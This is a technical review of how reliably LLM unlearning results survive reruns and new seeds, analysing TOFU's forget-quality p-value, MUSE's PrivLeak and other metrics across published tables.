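# How much reported progress in LLM unlearning survives new random seeds and reruns

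## What an unlearning result is and what can change when it is rerun

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of chosen training data from an already trained model. For a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to predict text, that data might be someone's private details, a copyrighted book, or material that would help a person build a weapon. The sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining is far too expensive to repeat for every deletion request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to adjust the existing model, hoping the result will be close to what retraining would have produced. For most of these methods, nobody can prove how close the result is, as Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) point out in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. The evidence that one method beats another is therefore experimental, and papers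 usually present it in a table with a row for each method and the best score in bold.

Each number in such a table is the result of a series of steps, several of which involve chance, so rerunning them changes the number. How much it changes, and whether the top method still ranks first, depends on which steps are randomized again.

### The benchmarks and the methods

Most comparisons use one of three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning experiments, around these three because they are the most cited and most used.

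To build the *TOFU* benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Since these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only by training on the benchmark's data. The forget set, the training examples whose influence should be removed, covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 of them). The remaining examples form the retain set, whose influence should stay.

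*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from real text, with BBC news articles from after August 2023 in one half and the Harry Potter novels in the other. In the news half, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens (word pieces) of articles and the retain set is another 1.6 million. In the books half, the novels are the forget set and pages from a fan wiki are the retain set. The benchmark tests an unlearned model on six points. The first four are whether the model still recites the forget set, whether it still answers questions about it, whether an attacker can tell that the forget set was in the training data, and how well the model does on the retain set. The other two are how these results hold up with larger forget sets and with one unlearning request after another.

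*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A method does well if accuracy on these questions falls while accuracy on general exams such as MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, stays about the same. Methods start from an off-the-shelf model, usually Zephyr-7B-beta, and nobody knows which of its training documents taught it the answers. There is therefore no forget set in the strict sense, and no retrained model to compare with. The number of questions also varies between papers. Li and colleagues count 4,157, while Dorna and colleagues count 3,668, which agrees with the breakdown in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) of roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Two WMDP scores may therefore come from different sets of questions,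 which is worth checking before comparing them.

Five methods recur in the tables:

- **Gradient ascent** trains on the forget set with the loss reversed, so that the correct answers become less likely.
- **GradDiff** (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent.
- **NPO**, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected answer and pushes its probability below the starting model's, with a push that fades as the probability drops.
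- **SimNPO**, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, is NPO without the comparison to the starting model, and with a correction for answer length.
- **RMU**, which comes from the WMDP team, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction on hazardous text and holds them near their old values on harmless text.

### One table entry from start to finish

In their comparison on TOFU, Dorna and colleagues give NPO an overall score of 0.15, while SimNPO ranks first with 0.53.

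It starts with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on all 4,000 question-answer pairs produces the target model, where unlearning begins. A number called the training seed determines the random choices in this step, such as the order of the pairs. Separately, fine-tuning the same base model in the same way on only the retain set, which has 3,600 pairs for the 10% split, produces the retrained reference (benchmark papers often call it the retain model). This reference shows how a model behaves when it hasn't been fine-tuned on the pairs about the forgotten authors.

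NPO then starts from the target model's weights and trains on the forget set for several passes, with some training on retained examples mixed in. The original TOFU code draws one retain example at random for each forget example. The order of the examples and their pairing depend on a second random number, the unlearning seed.

The next step is scoring. Some metrics need only the probability that the model assigns to a fixed answer. The truth ratio, for example, compares the probability of wrong answers to each question with that of a paraphrased correct answer. For other metrics, the model writes an answer, and the code measures its word overlap with the true one. TOFU's main scores are model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measurements of what the model can still do outside the forget set. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model and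 the retrained reference have the same distribution of truth ratios.

Dorna and colleagues combine ten metrics into three group scores. NPO gets 0.52 for memorization (higher means more forgetting), 0.99 for utility and 0.06 for privacy. The privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence to infer whether a text was in its training data. It is high when the attacks do about as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained reference. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value can pull down sharply. NPO's is 0.15, mainly because of its privacy score. If privacy had been 0.12, the overall score would have been 0.27.

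Tables rarely show the tuning step. The team allowed each method 27 tuning trials. For NPO, these combined three learning rates, three weights on the retain set and three values of a parameter that limits how far the model may drift. The team then reported the result from the setting with the best combination of memorization and utility. They had therefore run the later part of the chain many times before publishing, but never twice with the same setting.

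### Why one run cannot settle the claim

Suppose a laboratory retrains a model without the forget set, and does so a thousand times with a thousand seeds. It gets a thousand slightly different models. Now suppose it trains on everything and then unlearns, again a thousand times, with new seeds for both steps. The usual formal definition, which Zhao and colleagues take over from earlier work inspired by differential privacy, compares these two distributions of models. Call them μ and ν. The method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible models,

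μ(B) ≤ e^ε · ν(B) + δ and ν(B) ≤ e^ε · μ(B) + δ.

Let B be the set of models that recite a certain forget-set answer word for word, and suppose 2% of retrained models do so by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most about 3.2% of unlearned models may do the same. When ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, and the unlearning is exact. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not amount to exact unlearning.

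The definition applies to a procedure, and a single model is only one output of it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can produce the same model, so nobody can tell from the weights alone whether the influence of some data is gone. They concluded that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm.

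A table entry is usually based on one draw from each distribution. Suppose the unlearned model scores 0.40 on some metric and the retrained reference scores 0.45. The gap might be a real shortfall or the ordinary difference between two retrained models, and we can't tell which because one draw gives no estimate of spread. A single run can be strong evidence that a method failed, but not that it worked. For example, if an unlearned model recites whole pages of the forget set, that is strong evidence against the method, because a retrained model could hardly do the same.

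Maini and colleagues remark that a reference model trained with two different seeds may assign different probabilities to the forget set, which is one reason they built their test on the truth ratio. They note that the guidelines for a NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of the model, which they judge would take too much compute for LLMs. They instead compare two models over many questions. But 400 questions give 400 measurements of the same pair of models, and adding questions would not show how another pair might differ. The compute needed has since come down, at least for small models. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), Lanyon, Finke and colleagues needed about ten minutes to train a new billion-parameter target model on TOFU.

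### Where the variation comes from

Lanyon and colleagues write the whole experiment as evaluate(unlearn(train)), with one seed for training and one for unlearning. Chance can affect the result at each stage, and people's choices also affect it.

**Training seed.** Changing the training seed changes the target model. The image-classification papers that Lanyon and colleagues cite as common practice train one target and then repeat the unlearning three, five or ten times. A decomposition of the variance shows that averaging over those repeats cannot remove the variation that comes from the target. LLM researchers can download ready-made target models, which lets them compare methods from the same starting point but doesn't show how the results would differ with another target. The retrained reference also depends on a training seed, so the baseline for judging unlearning varies too.

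The **unlearning seed** fixes the order of the examples, the choice of retained examples and, for RMU, the random direction. Some methods have no random element, so ten repeats from the same target produce identical models and a spread of zero. This doesn't show how the method would do on another target. The spread can also depend on the length of the run. In a check with four seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports confidence intervals that are narrow over the first unlearning steps and steadily widen afterwards.

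**Choice of forget set.** Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets of 3,000 images by how strongly an image classifier had memorized them. Most methods did worse as memorization rose, but two methods that relabel the forgotten images did better, so the choice of data can change which method looks best. TOFU comes with fixed splits, and rerunning it without changing them does not measure this variation.

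**Sampling of answers.** TOFU generates answers with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so rerunning the same model gives the same answers unless small rounding differences change them. An evaluation that samples answers at random can get different answers each time.

**Code and hardware.** A fixed seed doesn't guarantee an identical model, because some GPU operations add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounding. Errors in code can have larger effects. Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code for SSD, an image-unlearning method that should be deterministic, averaged gradients within each batch before squaring them, so its results depended on how the seed shuffled the batches. In LLM work, Dorna and colleagues note that the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO used different formulas.

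**Tuning.** The published number depends on which settings the experimenters tried and on the score by which they chose among them.

### Kinds of rerun, and what it means to survive one

"We reran it" can describe quite different amounts of work.

| Kind of rerun | What stays fixed | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the measurement | The unlearned model and the scoring code | Sampled answers, rounding |
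| Rerunning the code with a new seed | Code, data and settings | The unlearning run; with a new training seed, the target model or the reference as well |
| Reimplementing the method | The published description and usually the data | The code, and every decision that the paper left out |

The first kind shows only how noisy the scoring is. The second comes closest to the formal definition, provided both seeds change. The third is the most demanding test, but its failures are hard to interpret because the method may be weak or the description incomplete. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that had shared code and data, and five of the fifteen that had shared only data.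 The gap is large, although the time limit accounts for some of the failures and none of the papers was about unlearning.

Gundersen and colleagues classify each repeated experiment as identical, consistent or failed, where "consistent" means the numbers differ but the conclusion stands. A rerun with a new seed will rarely give identical numbers, so the consistent cases are the interesting ones for unlearning. Whether a rerun is consistent depends on which of three conclusions, which differ in strength, a reader has drawn from the table.

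The weakest claim is about direction. It holds if method X scores higher than method Y and still does on the rerun. A claim about order covers the whole ranking, so with eight methods, as in Dorna and colleagues' table, 28 pairwise directions must all hold. A claim about size holds if the gap between two methods is about as large on the rerun as before.

If a rerun could shift any score in that table by up to 0.05 either way (an invented figure), SimNPO at 0.53 would still beat NPO at 0.15, so the direction of the result would survive. The order might change, because RMU, at 0.52, could easily take first place, and four methods near the bottom lie within 0.01 of one another. The size of the gap between SimNPO and NPO, published as 0.38, could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.48.

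## Why TOFU's forget-quality score moves by orders of magnitude

The 0.05 shift in that invented example would be small for forget quality, TOFU's own measure of forgetting. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700 and 0.367 for five seeds of SimNPO on the 10% split, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. Scores differ far more between methods. In the reference results that Dorna and colleagues maintain for checking OpenUnlearning runs, gradient ascent scores 1.06 × 10⁻²³⁹ on the same split. *Revisiting the Past*, a 2025 method paper, moved forget quality to its appendix because the metric was "highly sensitive, often producing very low values". *What Should Remain After Forgetting* (November 2026) still reports it for all three TOFU splits.

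Some of this movement reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how p-values are calculated, especially their dependence on the number of questions.

### From truth ratios to a p-value

For every question, TOFU has a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style. In an example from Maini and colleagues, the question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrase names historical fiction, and a wrong answer names romance. The truth ratio is

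R = [average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer | question)^(1/length),

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent keeps long answers from seeming unlikely just because they are long. If the wrong answers average 0.3 after this adjustment and the paraphrase gets 0.6, R is 0.5. A model that has learned the facts about an author tends to have low ratios on that author's questions. TOFU uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

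For any value x, one can compute the share of the n forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most x, and the same share for the retrained reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x. If 70% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.8, compared with 50% of the reference's, and the gap is no wider at any other x, then D is 0.2.

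The published score is a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues give the rule for rejecting that hypothesis at significance level α. With n questions on each side, it is

D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √(2/n).

The p-value is the α at which the two sides are equal. Squaring gives D² = −ln(α/2)/n, and solving for α gives

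p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²).

Block and colleagues use the same approximation, which is the first term of an infinite series. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) gives the series for the simpler case of one sample against a known distribution, where the first term is 2 exp(−2w²). For two samples of n questions each, w is D√(n/2). The approximation works well for mid-range D, but it goes above 1 when D is very small and is far too large when D is close to 1.

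### The same distance on 40, 200 and 400 questions

Because n is in the exponent, the same distance gives very different scores on TOFU's three splits (forget01, forget05 and forget10 in the code). The last two columns of this table are for the Llama-2-7B target model before any unlearning. The scores come from OpenUnlearning's reproducibility page, and the distances are calculated from those scores using the exact form of the test.

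| Split | Questions | Score if D = 0.2 | Lowest possible score | Target model's score | Target model's D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forget01 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.9 × 10⁻²³ | 1.27 × 10⁻³ | 0.43 |
| forget05 | 200 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 5.87 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.39 |
| forget10 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.06 × 10⁻²³⁹ | 4.35 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.37 |

The target model's score drops by more than 21 orders of magnitude from forget01 to forget10, even though its distance from the reference model gets slightly smaller. The score drops because forget10 has more questions, which give stronger evidence that the two models differ.

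The forget-quality score is lowest when the two models' truth ratios separate completely, with all of one model's ratios below all of the other's. With n ratios from each model, there are C(2n, n) ways to choose which places in the combined ranking belong to the unlearned model. If the two models had the same distribution, all of these ways would be equally likely, and exactly two of them give complete separation. The lowest possible score is therefore a p-value of exactly 2/C(2n, n), which is 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ for 200 questions and 1.06 × 10⁻²³⁹ for 400.

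These are the scores for gradient ascent on the reproducibility page, which has two TOFU tables, one for Llama-2-7B and one for Llama-3.2-1B. (The second table's retrained reference has a utility of 0.60 on forget01, in line with the 0.598 that *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports for Llama-3.2-1B.) Gradient ascent has the same two scores in both tables, and a model utility of zero in all four cases. The identical scores don't show how similar the two wrecked models are, because D was 1 in each case and the score could go no lower. The gap of 120 orders of magnitude between forget05 and forget10 doesn't measure a difference in performance either, since gradient ascent got the lowest possible score on each.

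Near the lowest possible score, a difference of a few questions can change forget quality by many orders of magnitude. On forget05 with Llama-2-7B, SimNPO at its default settings scores 1.06 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶, nearly thirteen orders of magnitude above gradient ascent. Its D is 0.97 instead of 1, a difference of six questions out of 200. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports a better trade-off between forgetting and retention "by up to eleven orders of magnitude". If that gain is in forget quality, how much improvement it represents depends on the starting score. At the bottom of the forget05 scale, a difference of five questions would be enough to produce it. On forget10, going from 10⁻¹² to 0.1 would be a substantial improvement, with D falling from about 0.27 to 0.09.

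### Why so few different scores appear on forget01

With 40 questions, each share is a multiple of 1/40, and so is D. The score can therefore take only these values in the range where methods usually compete:

| D | 5/40 | 6/40 | 7/40 | 8/40 | 9/40 | 10/40 | 11/40 | 12/40 | 13/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.029 |

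On the reproducibility page, the forget01 scores for Llama-3.2-1B include 0.92 for NPO, 0.77 for GradDiff, 0.58 for SimNPO, 0.27 for gradient ascent and 0.16 for RMU, all of which appear in the table above. The top three are on consecutive steps. A change in one question's truth ratio can move a method by one step, so a single question can account for the gap between each of these methods and the next.

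The steps are finer on the larger splits but don't disappear. Two versions of the reproducibility page give different forget05 scores for the Llama-2-7B target model, 1.33 × 10⁻¹³ and 5.87 × 10⁻¹⁴. These differ by a factor of more than two, although no unlearning is involved and the distances differ by only one question, 77/200 against 78/200.

### What the reference model's score of 1.0 means

The retrained reference has a forget quality of 1.0 in every table on the page because it is compared with itself, so a perfectly unlearned model would not necessarily score 1.0. OpenUnlearning's users download stored results for one retrained reference per model and split, and the code compares every other model with those results. In the reference's own row, the code compares the stored results with themselves, so D is zero and p is 1, whatever the reference is like.

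A second model, retrained on the same data with another seed, would have slightly different truth ratios and a D above zero. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give an example of how much such models can differ. They asked three retrained models, which differed only in their seeds, about the profession of an invented author's father. One gave the answer "a professional videographer" a probability of about 30%, while the other two gave it about 6% and 0.2%. However, the models broadly agreed on which professions were plausible, and all three gave "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" at least 15%.

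Maini and colleagues come closest to measuring this effect on forget quality. They compared retrained Llama-2-7B models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using questions that neither model in a pair had seen. The three pairs scored 0.77, 0.87 and 0.99. Because the models differ in their data and there is only one of each, we can't infer from these scores how much two seeds would differ. But a model that never trained on the forget set can still score 0.77, so it is hard to tell what a method gains by moving from 0.77 to 0.92.

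The usual theory of p-values can't be used to predict what a perfect method should score either, because it assumes independent samples, and here both models answer the same questions. For two independent samples from one distribution, the p-value is close to uniform between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 and falls below 0.05 about one time in twenty. In TOFU, a question whose wrong answers happen to sound natural will have a high ratio in both models. This makes the two sets of ratios more alike than independent samples would be, which pushes p towards 1. But a new seed might make a model a little more confident on every question, which would shift all its ratios together and push p down. Ratios for questions about the same author may also move together, and forget01 has only two authors. Retraining several references and comparing them with one another would show which effect is larger.

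### TOFU's own sanity checks

Maini and colleagues tested the score on models for which they knew whether the training data had included the forget set. They compared each retrained Llama-2-7B reference with the target model, the base model before any training on TOFU, and a model with random weights.

| Reference compared with | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, trained on all authors | 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.73 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
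| Base model, trained on none | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Random weights | 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.96 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The test easily distinguishes the target model from the reference on all three splits, which is the most important check. It also gives high p-values, from 0.90 to 0.99, on questions about retained authors, which both models were trained on.

The base model was never trained on TOFU's fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues expected the test to find it indistinguishable from the reference model, and they say it does. At the usual threshold of 0.05, however, the base model passes only on forget01. It fails on forget05, even though its distance from the reference is smaller there (0.145, compared with 0.25 on forget01), because forget05 has more questions. Part of the remaining distance probably exists because the reference learned the style of TOFU answers from the retain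 set. A low score can therefore reflect a difference unrelated to remembering the forget set.

They had also expected a model with random weights to score high on the forget set, and they warn that a model producing gibberish might have the same truth ratios as the reference. In their table, however, the random model scores about as badly as the target model, and on forget01 the two scores are identical. The scores can match even though the target model has learned everything about the forgotten authors and the random model has learned nothing, because D is an absolute difference and doesn't show on which side of the reference a model lies.

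### Why use such a test at all

There are good reasons to use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Maini and colleagues considered the t-test and the Wilcoxon test but rejected them because both compare central tendencies. A model that had fully forgotten half the authors and become overconfident about the rest might have the right average and still be quite unlike a retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect differences anywhere in the distribution, and it needs only one retrained model as a reference.

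Forget quality's insensitivity to direction is also partly an advantage. If the score were the probability of the correct answer, with lower being better, gradient ascent would get the best score by destroying the model. A retrained model still assigns some answers about an unknown author higher probability than others, and forget quality falls when an unlearned model departs from that pattern in either direction. Maini and colleagues saw gradient ascent come very close to the reference at some points of a five-epoch run. OpenUnlearning's script runs for ten epochs and ends with forget quality at its floor on the two larger splits. The codebases differ in other ways, but we would expect these results if gradient ascent passed the right amount of forgetting and kept going.

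Some broken models do score well. In Block and colleagues' experiments on forget05, RMU has an average forget quality of 0.53 and a model utility of 0.000 with every seed. Reading the two scores together, as Maini and colleagues suggest, would catch this case. It wouldn't catch a model that talks nonsense only about the forgotten authors, because model utility leaves out the forget set. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) found such a model with NPO in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. On forget10 it had a forget quality of 0.68 and a utility of 0.64, slightly above the target model's 0.62. When they applied the same statistical test to a gibberish detector's output on the model's answers about forgotten authors, the p-value was 1.5 × 10⁻¹³.

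### Dependence on the reference answer

The truth ratio uses the probabilities of six fixed sentences per question. Cho and colleagues changed one of them, the paraphrased answer. They used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. With the usual paraphrases, log forget quality rose from −20.73 before unlearning to −5.03 after. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original training answers, the score fell to −31.05. The score also fell when they unlearned 10%.

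Cho and colleagues describe these numbers as base-10 logarithms, but the lowest possible value for 40 questions on that scale is −22.7, so they may be natural logarithms. The drop is large either way. The model's behavior is consistent with the worse score, since it still gives the original answers word for word in the two examples the paper prints.

TOFU still has reason to keep its paraphrased answers, because a method could suppress one exact wording and leave the fact available in every other. Here, however, the paraphrases looked nearly forgotten while the original wording survived. Testing both would catch both failures, though Cho and colleagues doubt that any fixed list of wordings is enough, since the same fact can come back in many forms.

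Their alternative is to sample 100 answers per question from each model and measure how probable those answers are under the other model. As a baseline for chance variation, they made the same comparison between models retrained with three different seeds. None of the five unlearning methods they tried came close to that baseline. One of the five, IHL, had nearly the best possible forget quality on forget10, yet the model it produced answered a question about the profession of an author's father by repeating the word "the".

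### Averaging over seeds

Papers that rerun a method usually report the mean of its forget-quality scores. Mekala and colleagues average over three seeds, and Block and colleagues average over five. For GradDiff on forget10, Block and colleagues' five scores are 0.322, 0.002 and three that round to 0.000, with a mean of 0.065. Mekala and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of successful unlearning. By that rule, GradDiff's mean score passes even though four of its five runs fail badly. But the mean of several p-values isn't itself a p-value, so the threshold doesn't apply to it.

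The threshold is questionable even for a single run. A p-value above 0.05 shows only that the test didn't detect a difference, and a test with few questions detects only large differences. A model passes with a D of up to 0.30 on forget01, 0.135 on forget05 and 0.095 on forget10.

For three of Block and colleagues' methods on forget10, including their own T3-Unlearning, the scores are high enough to recover the distances behind them.

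| Method | Forget quality, seeds 1 to 5 | Mean | D, seeds 1 to 5 | Mean D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3-Unlearning | 0.758, 0.758, 0.758, 0.322, 0.758 | 0.671 | 0.048, 0.048, 0.048, 0.068, 0.048 | 0.052 |
| SimNPO | 0.967, 0.003, 0.641, 0.700, 0.367 | 0.536 | 0.035, 0.128, 0.053, 0.050, 0.065 | 0.066 |
| NPO | 0.094, 0.367, 0.322, 0.078, 0.065 | 0.185 | 0.088, 0.065, 0.068, 0.090, 0.093 | 0.081 |

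SimNPO's mean forget quality is almost three times NPO's. Their mean distances differ by only 0.015, while the distances for SimNPO's own runs span 0.093. Both measures rank the three methods in the same order, but SimNPO's lead over NPO looks much less secure in the last two columns. SimNPO's second run also looks like a different kind of result from its other four, which the mean of 0.536 doesn't show.

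The same caution applies when comparing settings of one method. Mekala and colleagues train the model on alternative answers to each forgotten question. On forget10, forget quality averaged over three seeds was 0.06, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.25 with one, two, five and ten alternatives, and they chose five. If these averages were scores from single runs, they would correspond to distances of roughly 0.09, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.07, all within the range that SimNPO covered when only the seed changed. SimNPO is a different method and was run on a different model, so this doesn't prove that the peak at five is noise, but it does make the peak weak evidence that five is the best setting.

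Taking logarithms before averaging makes failures count in proportion to their size, roughly as −nD². On the raw scale, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰ both count as zero, and a single lucky run can dominate the mean. But a single bad run can dominate the mean of the logarithms. Suppose four runs on forget10 score 0.9 and a fifth separates completely from the reference. The ordinary mean is 0.72 and the mean of the logarithms corresponds to a score of about 10⁻⁴⁸, neither of which describes any of the five runs. Log scores also still depend on n, so they can't be compared across splits, and they don't show whether a model has forgotten too little or too much.

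### Reporting the distance with an interval

Reporting D avoids most of this. It has the same range on every split, and readers can interpret it directly. A D of 0.07 means the two distributions are never more than seven percentage points apart. Adding the sign of the largest gap would show which side of the reference the model is on.

A bootstrap gives an interval for D without new training. The evaluator draws n questions at random from the forget set, with replacement, keeping each question's two truth ratios together, and computes D. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. On forget01 the interval would usually be wide, making it clear that NPO at 5/40 and SimNPO at 7/40 are hard to tell apart.

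D is biased upward because it is an absolute difference, which chance can only raise from zero. Two independent samples from the same distribution have an average D of about 0.19 with 40 questions and 0.06 with 400. Resampling adds to this bias, so the interval is most useful alongside the D between two retrained references on the same split. It is also safer to resample whole authors, since each accounts for 20 questions. This is feasible with the 20 authors in forget10 but hardly with the two in forget01. Because the interval comes from a single pair of models, it leaves out variation between seeds.

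## How stable the other unlearning scores are

Most other scores in unlearning tables are fractions between 0 and 1, so they can't drop by 200 orders of magnitude as forget quality can. They can still differ a lot between two similar models, and the reasons depend on how each score works.

### Probability, word overlap and exact recall

The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the true answer. A small change in the weights usually changes this probability only slightly, and the evaluator doesn't need to generate any text. But the score covers only one wording of the fact.

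ROUGE measures the word overlap between a generated answer and the true one. It can jump under greedy decoding because, when the two most probable next tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the weights can swap them and change the rest of the answer. ROUGE also counts words unrelated to the fact being tested. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that wrongly says Carmen Montenegro, TOFU's historical novelist, mostly writes fantasy. The answer scores 0.8 because most of its words match the true answer.

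Exact memorization and extraction strength test recall token by token. Exact memorization is the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranks first when given the true tokens before them. Extraction strength is one minus the smallest share of the answer that must be given as a prompt for the model to complete the rest without a mistake, so it depends on the position of the last mistake. If a model gets 19 of 20 tokens right, its exact memorization is 0.95 wherever the mistake is, but its extraction strength is 0.90 if the mistake is at the second token and 0.05 if it is at the nineteenth. Averaging over TOFU's 400 questions smooths out these jumps, unless a new seed shifts many answers in the same direction.

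### Membership inference and PrivLeak

A membership inference attack gives each text a number. The usual measure of how well it separates training texts from unseen ones is the AUC, the probability that a random text from one group gets a higher number than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing. MUSE uses the Min-K% Prob attack, which considers only the least probable tokens in each text, and compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference:

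PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of reference) ÷ AUC of reference.

Zero is ideal. A large negative value means the model still responds to the forget set as it does to text it was trained on. A large positive value means its response to the forget set is even further from that than its response to unseen text, which also makes the forget set identifiable.

On MUSE's news half, Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 0.47 for the reference model. A change of 0.01 in AUC therefore moves PrivLeak by about two points, on a scale from −100 to about 113. Their target band of −5 to 5 allows the AUC to differ from the reference's by only 0.024. With n texts in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 1/√(6n). For 100 texts per group, that is 0.041, or almost nine points of PrivLeak. Some of this error cancels because both models score the same texts, but the band is still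 narrow. *EvoMU* (2026) also warns that Min-K% Prob can vary strongly with the evaluation split and the random sample of data.

Published PrivLeak scores for the same method can differ widely. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) repeats several of MUSE's experiments and then compresses the unlearned models to 4 bits per weight. These are the scores on the news half:

| Method | Lee and colleagues | *Catastrophic Failure*, full precision | *Catastrophic Failure*, 4 bits |
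|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.2 | 40.4 | 24.5 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 14.5 | −71.6 |
| GradDiff | 108.1 | 87.1 | −99.1 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 105.8 | 107.2 | −99.8 |

The two papers give identical scores for the target model, so they probably started from the same one. Yet gradient ascent scores better than NPO in the first column and worse in the second. This reversal may come from a change of settings rather than chance. Both methods also left a model with zero utility, and PrivLeak seems especially erratic for models this badly damaged. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports −19.00 and 51.97 for gradient ascent in its two sets of results, again with zero utility. The large positive scores for GradDiff and for NPO with retain-set training are much more consistent.

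The last column shows a different kind of fragility, to quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 at 4 bits). Unlearning often changes the weights so little that many round to the same value as in the target model, and the model recovers the forgotten text. GradDiff looks over-unlearned before quantization and almost untouched afterward. The retrained reference changes by only −2.2 points, so rounding alone doesn't cause such a large change.

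*GROM* (2026) describes its PrivLeak score of −3.80 on MUSE's news half as its most important change, since NPO and GradDiff score above 100. Sampling error could hardly explain a gap that large. But −3.80 is only about 0.018 in AUC from the reference, so a method that scores 5 or −10 might be just as close. The privacy scores in *DUSK* (2025) aren't directly comparable with MUSE's because they use a different attack, Min-K%++.

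### OpenUnlearning's test of twelve metrics

Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on models for which they knew the correct result. Using Llama-3.2-1B and TOFU's 10% split, they checked whether each metric detects knowledge that is present and whether its result still holds after someone alters the model.

For the first test, they trained two pools of 30 models, one with the knowledge and one without it. Each pool combined three kinds of training data, five learning rates and two checkpoints (after 5 and 10 epochs). The models with the knowledge learned facts about the forgotten authors from the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers or biographies. The models without it trained on the retain set alone, with wrong answers about the forgotten authors, or with biographies of real celebrities. Faithfulness is the AUC for telling the pools apart, which is the probability that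 a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it.

The second test drew on about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. The team removed models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and, for each metric, those that the metric didn't classify as unlearned. They then quantized models to 4 bits, or trained them on the forget set again for one epoch. The two robustness scores are

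Q = min(score before quantization ÷ score after, 1)

R = min(change in the retrained reference's score ÷ change in the unlearned model's score, 1).

(The paper's text swaps "before" and "after", which would give a perfect Q to a metric that rose after quantization.) If a memorization score goes from 0.10 to 0.20 after quantization, Q is 0.5. If relearning raises the reference's score by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, R is also 0.5, because the unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast as a model that had never seen them. Robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness.

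| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
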